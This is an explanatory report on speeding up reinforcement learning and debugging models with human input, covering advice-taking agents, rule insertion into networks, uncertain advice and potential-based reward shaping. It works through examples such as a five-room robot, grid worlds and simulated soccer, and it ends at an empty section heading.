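# Giving Machine Learners Human Knowledge to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning and Debug Models

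## What it means to give a learner human knowledge

A machine-learning system usually learns its behaviour from data and a score that measures how well it is doing. People often know things about a task that are in neither. Researchers have given learners this knowledge in many forms, including written rules, extra rewards, praise, recorded performances and corrections to the learner's reasons. They do this because a learner that gets help may need less practice, and because a person who can see why a trained model goes wrong may be able to fix it. In this report, *human input* means anything a person supplies beyond the ordinary training data and the task's own score.

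The hope of saving practice is strongest in reinforcement learning, where practice is all the learner has.

### Learning from reward alone

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions in an environment without anyone labeling the correct ones. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run.

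A robot starts in the first of five rooms in a row. Each room has a left door and a right door. One leads to the next room, and the other ends the attempt and sends the robot back to the start. The correct side varies from room to room. The robot earns a reward of 1 for entering the fifth room and 0 for everything else. The room it stands in is the *state*, the two doors are its *actions*, and each attempt is an *episode*. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts now. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step further off is worth nine tenths as much.

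The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can expect after taking it. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, give the rule as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

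where the agent took action *a* in state *s*, received reward *r* and landed in state *s′*. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, made up of the reward just received and the best Q-value on offer in the new state. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Now and then it takes a random one, since an action it never tries can never turn out to be better.

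Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The robot picks doors at random, and as long as it fails, every reward is 0 and the update changes nothing. To reach the fifth room it has to guess four doors correctly in a row, which takes 16 episodes on average. When it gets there, only the Q-value of the last door changes, from 0 to 0.5, because the earlier doors led to rooms whose Q-values were still 0 at the time. The next time the robot reaches the fourth room, the Q-value of the door that led there rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. In this way the reward affects the Q-values of earlier doors one room at a time. After enough practice, the Q-values of the four correct doors settle at 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The robot needs about 30 episodes before it prefers the correct door in every room, and more than half of them pass before it sees any reward.

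With 21 rooms instead of five, the robot has to guess 20 doors correctly in a row, and the first reward takes about a million episodes. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a similar chain to show that the wait grows exponentially with the distance to the reward, and compares it to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game known for being hard to explore. A small reward close to the start can make exploration even harder. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) includes a test called RiverSwim, in which an agent moves along a row of six states in a river. Choosing left at the near end gives a reward of 5 each time, or 1,000 over an episode of 200 steps. Choosing right at the far end gives 10,000, but the agent has to swim against the current for many steps, with no sign of progress, before it can discover this. An agent that only repeats what has already brought it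 rewards will never find the larger one.

Random search can be slow even without the rule in the rooms that a single mistake ends the attempt. Whitehead (1991) analysed Q-learning in an idealised kind of maze where a wrong move only takes the agent further from the goal. The agent moves at random until its first success. If random moves lead away from the goal even slightly more often than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the maze. With 55 moves away for every 45 towards, each extra step of depth multiplies the time by roughly 1.2. Whitehead then added a critic who watches the agent and immediately judges its last action. With the critic, the search time grows at most linearly with the number of states. If the critic judges only a tenth of the steps, the bound is ten times larger but still linear. The proof requires a critic who is never wrong, which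 no human teacher can guarantee.

*The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* disputes the more pessimistic half of this picture. It proves that Q-learning becomes tractable on goal-reaching tasks if the designer penalizes the agent for every action or changes the starting values in its table. When actions are penalized and untried actions still have a value of 0, places the agent has visited look worse than places it hasn't, so it explores the maze methodically instead of wandering. But someone has to choose the penalty or the starting values, so the result is at least as much evidence that a little human knowledge helps as that it is unnecessary. The penalty can also backfire in the five rooms, where a robot penalized for every step may learn to take the wrong door at once because that ends the penalties.

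### Measuring what the help is worth

*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure it from a learning curve, a graph of performance against the amount of training. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists the usual measurements for a related problem, in which the help comes from earlier training on a different task. The same measurements apply to human help. The jumpstart is the starting level of performance, before any training on the task itself. The time to threshold is the amount of training the agent needs to reach a fixed level. The final level is the performance at which the curve flattens out.

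An invented example shows how much these measures can disagree. An agent with advice starts at 40 per cent success, reaches 80 per cent after 200 episodes and levels off at 85. The same agent without advice starts at 5 per cent, reaches 80 after 1,000 episodes and levels off at 95. The advised agent has a much higher starting level, but that measures its performance before it has learned anything. Advice makes learning five times faster if the threshold is 80 per cent, but the advised agent never reaches a threshold of 90. The agent without advice has the higher final level, but this matters only if there is time to wait for it, and Taylor and Stone point out that it can be hard to tell when a learner has stopped improving. They recommend reporting several measures together, and warn that none of them supports comparisons between different tasks. For example, a fivefold speed-up in a maze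 and a twofold speed-up on a robot arm don't show which method is better.

The measured saving in training also depends on the unit. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list episodes, single actions, processor time and clock time as possible units. If advice keeps an agent alive longer, each episode contains more actions, so a saving in episodes can shrink or disappear when measured in actions.

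Training on earlier tasks also takes time, and a researcher can either include that time in the total or leave it out as already spent. Taylor and Stone thought including it might suit cases where a human guides the agent, but most of the methods they surveyed assumed human guidance and were evaluated without counting that time.

The person's time is a fourth quantity to count. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that an agent may need millions of samples to learn a video game, and that ways of helping it differ in how much information they deliver for a given amount of human effort. A person must be able to do a task well to demonstrate it, but only needs to recognise a good attempt to judge one. Whether a method is worth the effort also depends on the setting. One that halves the number of episodes but needs a person to watch every one makes little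 sense in a fast simulator, where running more episodes is easy, but a lot of sense on a physical robot that breaks when it falls over.

### Kinds of advice

Najar and Chetouani define advice as teaching signals that a teacher can communicate "without executing the task". Advice therefore differs from demonstration, in which the teacher performs the task and the agent learns from the record.

They first divide advice by whether it depends on the situation. *General advice* does not, so a person can write it down before training begins. It may be a constraint, such as a ban on certain actions, or an instruction, such as an if-then rule or a step-by-step plan. *Contextual advice* only makes sense at a particular moment. Telling the robot "left" is useless unless it is in a particular room, so the agent has to interpret the advice using its own state. People mostly give contextual advice live,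 but they can also comment on a recording if each remark is tied to a specific point in it.

Contextual advice can be guidance or feedback. *Guidance* concerns the agent's next action and narrows the choice to a few options or to one. It can be as small as "take the left door" or as large as "get to the third room", which leaves the agent to work out the steps. *Feedback* concerns something the agent has already done. *Evaluative* feedback grades the action with a number between −1 and 1, a button press, a "bravo" or a ranking of recorded attempts. *Corrective* feedback gives the action the agent should have taken.

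The advantage of correcting a learner over grading its choices grows with the number of possible actions. If there are two doors and the learner is told its choice was wrong, it knows the other is right. If there are twenty, it still has nineteen to choose from, whereas a correction would identify the right one. But to correct the learner, the teacher has to know which door is right, not just recognise a wrong one.

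The original papers use these terms inconsistently. "Feedback" sometimes means grades and sometimes corrections, and a few authors count demonstrations as advice. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and identified nine dimensions, which cover the person and the interface as well as the message. Their scheme covers unintentional facial expressions and the teacher's exhaustion. It also centres on a case that looks rather different from the robot's, where the task has no reward and people's comparisons between outputs are used instead, as they commonly are when developers fine-tune language models. The older, simpler scheme is easier to use for tracing how one particular message changes a learner.

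### From a sentence to a changed policy

The idea of a program that improves by being told things goes back to the "Advice Taker" of John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Later researchers broke the process into five steps, which Najar and Chetouani describe. Suppose the doors leading onward in the robot's building all happen to be blue, and a teacher who has noticed this types "take the blue door".

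1. The system requests or receives the advice, here a typed sentence.
2. It converts the sentence into an internal representation, perhaps a rule of the form "if a door is blue, choose it".
3. It converts the rule into something usable. The robot has no action called "take the blue door". It has left, right and a camera, so some part of the system must find the blue patch in the picture and work out which side it is on. The literature calls this step operationalisation.
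4. It integrates the result with what it already knows, for instance by raising the Q-value of whichever door is blue.
5. It judges the value of the advice, ideally by checking whether blue doors do lead to more reward.

Most designers handle the second step by deciding in advance what each signal will mean. That saves trouble, but every new task then needs a programmer, and teachers can't use signals of their own. Some newer systems learn the meanings instead.

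At the fourth step, a designer can add the advice to the reward, the Q-values or the policy, or use it only to influence the choice of a single action. An extra reward changes the agent's objective, whereas influencing an action leaves the objective unchanged and affects only which experiences the agent collects.

The last step gets the least attention, and Najar and Chetouani observe that steps three to five often merge in practice. As a crude substitute for judging advice, Whitehead's agent keeps a decaying average of the critic's remarks, so advice fades when the critic stops repeating it. This protects the agent against outdated advice, but good advice fades as fast as bad advice.

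### Debugging and shortcuts

Advice can be given before the learner has done anything, but debugging requires a model that already misbehaves. A programmer debugging ordinary software looks for the faulty lines, but a trained model's behaviour comes from numbers that no one wrote by hand. Debugging such a model means finding a systematic error, explaining its cause, and repairing the model so that the error stops. For example, an email sorter has a bug if it files every message from a colleague under "work" because it relies on the colleague's name, but a single misfiled email does not count as a bug in this sense.

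*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes debugging a model with *explanations*, accounts of which inputs drove its output. Explanations are used both to spot bugs and to get corrections from people. The paper starts with EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows the user which words pushed a message towards a category and how strongly. The user can then raise or lower a word's weight. Users ordinarily correct a sorter by relabelling the message, for example by marking a colleague's note about baseball as personal, but a new label doesn't let them choose which words the sorter relies on. With EluciDebug, users understood the sorter better and adapted it to their needs faster.

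Explanations are most useful when a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons. Teso and colleagues mention image classifiers that rely on a watermark that happens to appear with the correct label. Such a model scores well in training and its flaw is hard to detect with ordinary tests, but it does badly on images without the watermark.

The watermark is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a very simple example, in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers broke the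 link between shape and position, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People choose shape without thinking, so it does not occur to them to mention it, but nothing in the pictures favours it over the other two. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which ties shortcuts to misleading correlations in the data, stresses that such a correlation can be perfect. Here position correlates perfectly with the label, so no training picture counts against the position rule, and a million more of the same kind would not help. A designer's knowledge would help. For example, Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an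 image, could not have taken this shortcut.

The blue doors are also a shortcut, but one that the teacher supplied. With this advice, the robot gets through all five rooms on its first attempt, which would look excellent on a learning curve. But the same robot fails in the first room of a building where the blue doors are the wrong ones.

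## Rules inserted into the learner as advice

In 1958 McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would deduce what to do from facts people stated in a formal language. In 1981 Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow, who set out the five steps from a sentence to a changed policy, worked on advice for the card game Hearts. Players in this game try not to win rounds that contain hearts. The system had to turn advice such as "avoid taking points" into something like "play a low card when the round contains points".

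Neither project used reinforcement learning. Maclin and Shavlik's *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994) combined advice with Q-learning. An observer watches the agent train and can type in a rule at any time, and the agent revises the rule based on the rewards it later receives.

### Turning a rule into network units

Maclin and Shavlik's agent computes its Q-values with a neural network instead of storing them in a table, because it can encounter too many different situations to list. The network takes in what the agent senses and produces one Q-value for each action. Between the inputs and outputs are hidden units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the Q-values match the agent's experience.

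The observer writes the advice in a small programming language. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on the 1994 paper, gives two examples from a video game. In the first, if an enemy is near and to the west and an obstacle is near and to the north, the agent should move east and then north, which puts the obstacle between it and the enemy. In the second, if the agent is surrounded but has room to push an obstacle east, it should keep pushing and moving east until it can't push any further or is no longer surrounded. A programmer has to define terms such as "near" and "surrounded" beforehand.

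The translation of rules into units comes from an earlier method, KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks). As *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* explains, the connections in such a network copy the structure of the rules. Each conclusion becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a connection into that unit.

Take the rule "if an enemy is near and it is to the west, move east". Its unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 when their conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Each input has a weight of 4, and the unit subtracts a threshold of 6 from the total:

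$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4x_1+4x_2-6)}}$$

When both conditions hold, the total is 8 − 6 = 2 and the output is about 0.88. When only one holds, the total is 4 − 6 = −2 and the output is about 0.12. The unit therefore behaves roughly like a logical "and". Lowering the threshold to 2 turns it into an "or", because a single condition then gives a total of 4 − 2 = 2 and an output of about 0.88.

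The imprecision matters when rules build on each other. Suppose two such units feed a second rule, and two units of that kind feed a third. With the same weights, a situation that satisfies every condition gives 0.88 at the first rule, 0.74 at the second and 0.48 at the third. Larger weights prevent this decline. With weights of 10 and a threshold of 15, a unit produces 0.993 when both conditions hold. But training corrects the weights on the conditions in proportion to the slope of the output curve. The slope at 0.993 is about a sixteenth of the slope at 0.88, so the rule with larger weights is much harder to revise.

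The method connects the new unit to the output for moving east so that the rule affects behaviour. If that connection has a weight of 2, the rule adds 1.76 to the Q-value of moving east when both conditions hold and 0.24 when only one does. Plans with several steps require memory, so the translation adds units that record the agent's last action. In the plan to move east and then north, the second step raises the Q-value of moving north only if the agent has just moved east.

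From then on the rule consists of ordinary weights, which ordinary training can change. Towell and Shavlik point out that the inserted rules can therefore be incomplete or even wrong. Suppose that moving east is worth nothing in this situation, so the extra 1.76 is all error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first visit lowers the connection's weight from 2 to about 1.85, and nine visits halve it. Training can also adjust the weights on the conditions, which keeps the rule but changes when it applies. The observer can also give new advice that counteracts the old. Without such help, the agent gets rid of a bad rule only by following it and doing badly, so a bad rule about a rare situation can last a long time.

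### The grid-world experiments

Maclin and Shavlik tested the method in a grid world with enemies, obstacles and rewards to collect. The agent can move or push in four directions, or do nothing. They trained agents for 1,000 episodes, inserted one of four pieces of advice and trained them for another 2,000. Agents without advice trained for the full 3,000. Nandivada lists the results:

| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
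|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Being surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Advice raised the total reward by 30 to 52 per cent. The content of the advice evidently mattered. Agents with advice on eliminating enemies captured almost three times as many enemies as agents without advice, and agents with advice on being surrounded survived the longest. These differences make it unlikely that the gains came simply from the extra hidden units, which give an advised network more capacity.

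In a second experiment, Maclin and Shavlik inserted the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes, and the agents ended up with about the same reward each time. Giving advice earlier therefore makes the improvement come sooner but doesn't make it larger. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) adds that a second piece of advice can bring further gains and that their method gains more from advice than a simpler method does, but all of these gains depend on the advice being good.

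### Advice as a soft constraint

In the network version, something has to fix how much a rule adds to a Q-value, and a person who knows soccer has no idea what that number should be. Shavlik's group later replaced it with a plain preference between two actions. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006), in *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write such advice as

$$Bx \le d \;\Rightarrow\; Q_p(x) - Q_n(x) \ge \beta$$

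Here *x* lists measurements of the current situation, and *B* and *d* define the situations the rule covers. In those situations, the Q-value of the preferred action *p* should exceed that of the other action *n* by at least a small margin β. For example, a soccer player within a distance of 10 from the goal should prefer shooting to moving ahead.

The agent computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the measurements. After every 25 games it chooses the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

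$$\text{ModelSize} + C \times \text{DataMisfit} + \mu \times \text{AdviceMisfit}$$

ModelSize is the sum of the sizes of the weights, which keeps the model simple. DataMisfit measures disagreement with the games the agent has played, and AdviceMisfit measures disagreement with the advice. The numbers *C* and μ set the penalty for each kind of disagreement.

In one of the group's simulated soccer games, the agent earns 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise, so a Q-value is roughly the chance of scoring. Suppose the agent estimates from its games so far that this chance is 0.3 if it shoots and 0.4 if it moves ahead, and that β is 0.1. The Q-values then fall 0.2 short of the advice. The agent can change them to satisfy the advice but fit its data less well, accept a penalty of μ × 0.2, or compromise between the two. It chooses the Q-values with the lowest combined penalty for misfitting the data and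 the advice, so it may follow, refine or ignore the advice. If the penalty for departing from the advice were infinite, the agent could never override it.

The penalty halves every 1,000 games, so about 3 per cent of it remains after 5,000 games and 0.1 per cent after 10,000. Good advice fades as fast as bad advice, as it did in Whitehead's agent, but the soccer player has thousands of games to learn from by the time the advice has faded. Losing good advice matters most in rare situations, because the agent may still have little experience of them.

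*Transfer Learning via Advice Taking* (Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, 2009) used this method to carry skills from one soccer game to another. A program analyzed the agent's successful play in the first game and generated rules about when each action worked. A person then matched up the players in the two games and could add tips such as "shoot when close to the goal". The method sped up learning substantially, but the agent used the tips and the automatic rules together, so the result is weak evidence for the value of the human input alone.

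### Advice in ordinary English

Both methods require someone who can write formal rules. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues tried to remove that requirement in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004). They wrote English versions of 500 rules from a coaching competition for simulated soccer teams, then trained a program to translate them back into the competition's formal language. The program translated about a third of new sentences perfectly and got most of the rest mostly right. Current language models would translate much better, but the researchers also had trouble with rules already written in the formal language.

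In their soccer experiments, three players tried to keep the ball from two opponents for as long as possible. The advice was four rules already written in the formal language. Whenever a rule applied, a separate component always added 2 to the value of the action it recommended, or subtracted 2 from the value of the action it warned against. If a rule recommended a bad action, the agent had to lower its own estimate of that action's value until the total was accurate.

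A rule to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres gave the clearest improvement. A rule to pass to a teammate in an empty quarter of the field also helped. To the researchers' surprise, neither rule made the players learn faster, but both raised the level of play they reached. A rule about open passing lanes helped less, and a warning against passing along the edges made no consistent difference.

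Combining rules was usually worse than using one of them alone, though still better than no advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspect that conflicting rules cancel out. If one rule adds 2 to the value of holding the ball and another adds 2 to the value of passing it, the difference between the two values stays the same.

### When people leave out the condition

Most people leave conditions such as "within 8 metres" out of their advice. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain how to play a Mario video game, in which the player runs to the right past enemies and over chasms. None of them gave a distance, a speed or any other number. They talked about objects and what to do with them, as in "jump on enemies".

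*Object-focused advice* uses remarks like this without asking for the missing condition. It links an object to an action, such as a coin to jumping right, and the agent tries the action wherever it meets the object. For each position of the coin relative to Mario, the agent follows the advice a fixed number of times, perhaps 25, while updating its Q-values. After that it relies on the Q-values alone. One agent, advised to jump right when it met an enemy, learned that this works when the enemy is a medium distance to the right and fails when the enemy is directly overhead.

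After 400 rounds of practice, an agent guided by the best of five advisers fell into chasms 16 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for an agent without advice. The researchers identified the best adviser from the results, so a typical person's advice would probably help less. An agent given deliberately harmful advice also ended at 34 per cent, because its bad early experiences soon led it to choose other actions.

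Mediocre advice could be harder to unlearn than harmful advice. If the advised action earns a small reward, its Q-value is positive, so the agent may keep choosing it and take a long time to find an action that earns more.

The way the researchers asked for advice also affected its quality. When people explained freely, no one gave advice about chasms, although they were the most common cause of death in the game. When the researchers asked for one action per object, almost every answer was "jump", but Mario eventually loses if he only jumps on the spot. Krening and colleagues attribute these answers to the effort of fitting advice into a set form while speaking. They trained the agents on advice from a third format, a written survey with pictures of the objects and a list of actions.

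They also tried to separate advice from warnings automatically by the tone of each sentence. At first this classified only 56 per cent of the free explanations correctly, partly because sentences such as "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" sounded negative. Judging the clauses of negative sentences separately raised the figure to 83 per cent.

### Agents that ask

An agent can ask for advice where it is least sure what to do. The agent in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) describes each situation as a list of facts about objects, such as "the oxygen is low" or "the player is left of the ladder". After each round of training, it finds the situation in which its policy is most evenly split between actions and shows it to an expert. The expert names the best action and can also point out which facts matter. In Seaquest,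 a submarine game, the expert might answer "move up" and point to the low oxygen. The advice then applies whenever oxygen is low, wherever the divers are.

The agent could ask only three questions in Kangaroo, a climbing game, and five in Seaquest. After 300,000 steps of training, it scored 55 in Kangaroo and 110 in Seaquest. Without the expert's relevant facts, it scored 51 and 40. Three other methods scored 0 in Kangaroo, and the best of them scored about 20 in Seaquest. This comparison favors the new method because methods that rely mainly on neural networks typically need millions of steps. The researchers had also removed some of the games' dangers.

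Comparing versions of the same agent is more informative. In Kangaroo with a monkey as an enemy, the agent satisfied one of four reference rules for good play without advice, three with recommended actions, and all four when the relevant facts were added. In Seaquest the corresponding figures were 21, 44 and 75 per cent. GPT-5 wrote the reference rules, so these figures measure agreement with a language model's description of good play.

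Golivand and colleagues describe their advice as a soft constraint, because the agent follows it only with a certain probability. But whenever the agent takes the advised action, the update sets that action's Q-value at least a small margin above every alternative, even if the action went badly. The researchers ran into this kind of problem when they gave the Kangaroo agent a standing rule before training, "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". The goal is at the top, but the rule inflated the Q-value of climbing, and the agent learned to go down the ladder so that it could go up again. Badly chosen extra rewards can cause the same loop. Checking agents against the reference rules was a poor way to detect this fault, since agents with standing advice alone still satisfied all three rules for the simpler game.

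### Advice with a stated degree of uncertainty

A person could state how unsure they are, so that the agent gives less weight to uncertain advice. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) tested this on a frozen lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The adviser rates a square from −2 to +2, and the method turns the rating and its uncertainty *u* into a belief *b* that the square is good and a disbelief *d*, where *b*, *d* and *u* add up to 1. A rating of +2 with an uncertainty of 0.5 gives *b* = 0.5, *d* = 0 and *u* = 0.5.

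The method treats the agent's own policy as a second opinion. At the start the agent chooses each of the four directions with probability 0.25, so for the move onto that square *b* = 0.25, *d* = 0.75 and *u* = 0. The combined belief is

$$\frac{b_1u_2+b_2u_1+b_1b_2}{1-(b_1d_2+b_2d_1)} = \frac{0+0.125+0.125}{1-0.375} = 0.4$$

The numerator adds up the ways the two opinions are compatible, and the denominator removes the part where they contradict each other. After the probabilities of the four directions are rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of the recommended move rises from 0.25 to about 0.35. If the adviser had been certain, it would have risen to 0.57.

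The lake had 144 squares, a fifth of them holes, and the agent received a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent without advice reached the goal 698 times on average. The table shows the averages when a human adviser rated 10 or 5 per cent of the squares.

| Stated uncertainty | Advice on 10% of squares | Advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
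| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Ratings for about 14 squares were enough to turn a mostly failing agent into a mostly successful one. At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, the differences from the agent without advice were not statistically significant.

The adviser was one of the two researchers and knew the whole map, and the researchers chose the uncertainty values. The experiment therefore measures how much the agent loses when a correct adviser expresses doubt. It does not test whether expressing doubt protects the agent when the adviser is wrong, which is the main reason to express it. The formula suggests that it should. If an adviser wrongly rates a safe square at −2 with full confidence, the probability of stepping onto it drops to zero, so the agent never goes there and can't discover the mistake. With an uncertainty of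 0.5, the probability before rescaling is still about 0.14.

### Advice that only guides exploration

*Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, describes a more cautious design. The agent builds a model of its environment and plans with it. The design uses advice only to decide which unexplored parts of the environment the agent should visit first, and keeps it out of the Q-values and the policy. The adviser can state an order of events, such as "get the key and then go to the door", without naming the actions. However bad the advice is, the agent eventually explores everything it can reach, so it ends up with an optimal policy, or a nearly optimal one if the outcomes of actions depend partly on chance.

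The researchers tested the agent in grids of four connected rooms with locked doors, painful nails and deadly holes. Without advice, it never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice to fetch the keys and open the doors was not enough, because the agent kept falling into holes on the way. It did best when the researchers also advised it to avoid the holes and nails.

The guarantee doesn't cover speed. In a large room with one key and one door, agents advised to fetch the key found a workable route early, but agents without advice reached the best policy sooner because they had explored the nearby squares first. The guarantee also requires an environment small enough to explore completely, which rules out most problems where people would want to give advice.

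## Extra rewards that encode human hints

Toro Icarte and colleagues protected the agent's final policy by using advice only to steer exploration. Many designers are less cautious and put their hints into the reward. In *reward shaping*, the designer adds an extra reward *F* to the task reward *R*, and the agent learns from the sum. The name comes from experimental psychology. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recall how B. F. Skinner trained a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it.

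### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to the goal. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, puts the training at 1,700 practice rides and notes that the agent still couldn't ride in a straight line.

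Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the end of the row gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1, so the pair earns +1. Without discounting, an agent that steps back and forth for long enough can earn more than any fixed reward at the goal.

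The designer can fix this by subtracting the bonus when the agent steps back. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4, so the two steps total −2, the same as without the bonus. The difference between the two rewards still gives the agent an immediate hint about direction.

The same mistake occurs in other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

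### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, as an estimate of how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. Adding such an extra reward provably does not change which policies are optimal.

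Adding up the extra rewards along a path shows why. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, they come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent loses on leaving each intermediate state what it gained on entering it, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the last state's term to zero. Every policy that starts in *s*₀ then loses the same amount, Φ(*s*₀), so their ranking stays the same. Single steps around a loop can still earn positive extra rewards, but they give no policy an advantage for looping.

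The proof uses the Bellman equation, which the Q-values of an optimal policy must satisfy. It sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = E\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Here *E* is the average over the states the action may lead to. Subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(*s′*) on the right:

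$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = E\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

The terms γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) are the extra reward *F*, so *Q*\*(*s*,*a*) − Φ(*s*) satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so these are the shaped task's optimal Q-values. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(*s*) from the value of every action in state *s*, and the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

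Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward that doesn't meet this condition leads to a suboptimal policy in some task, though it may do no harm in others. For example, a designer who doesn't know the building can't tell whether a bonus of 0.2 for every left door is safe. The bonus would not change the best route through the five rooms, because the correct doors are worth at least 0.729. But in a building with an endless loop of left doors, walking the loop would be worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, which is more than the robot could earn by reaching the fifth room.

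A designer who knows something about the task has more freedom in choosing extra rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews practical methods that use extra assumptions. One adjusts novelty bonuses using the agent's own value estimates. On Montezuma's Revenge, it kept the benefit of those bonuses, whereas earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploration without shaping.

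Ng and colleagues tested potentials in grids where the agent starts in the corner opposite the goal. In Klassen's description, every step gives a reward of −1, and a move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The agent should therefore get about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step. The researchers set the potential to minus the distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 8 steps away has a potential of −10, roughly the reward the agent can still expect from there. They also tried half that potential. In a harder grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the trip. Agents learned faster with shaping than without it, even when the potential was only half the estimate.

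### Shaping as a better first guess

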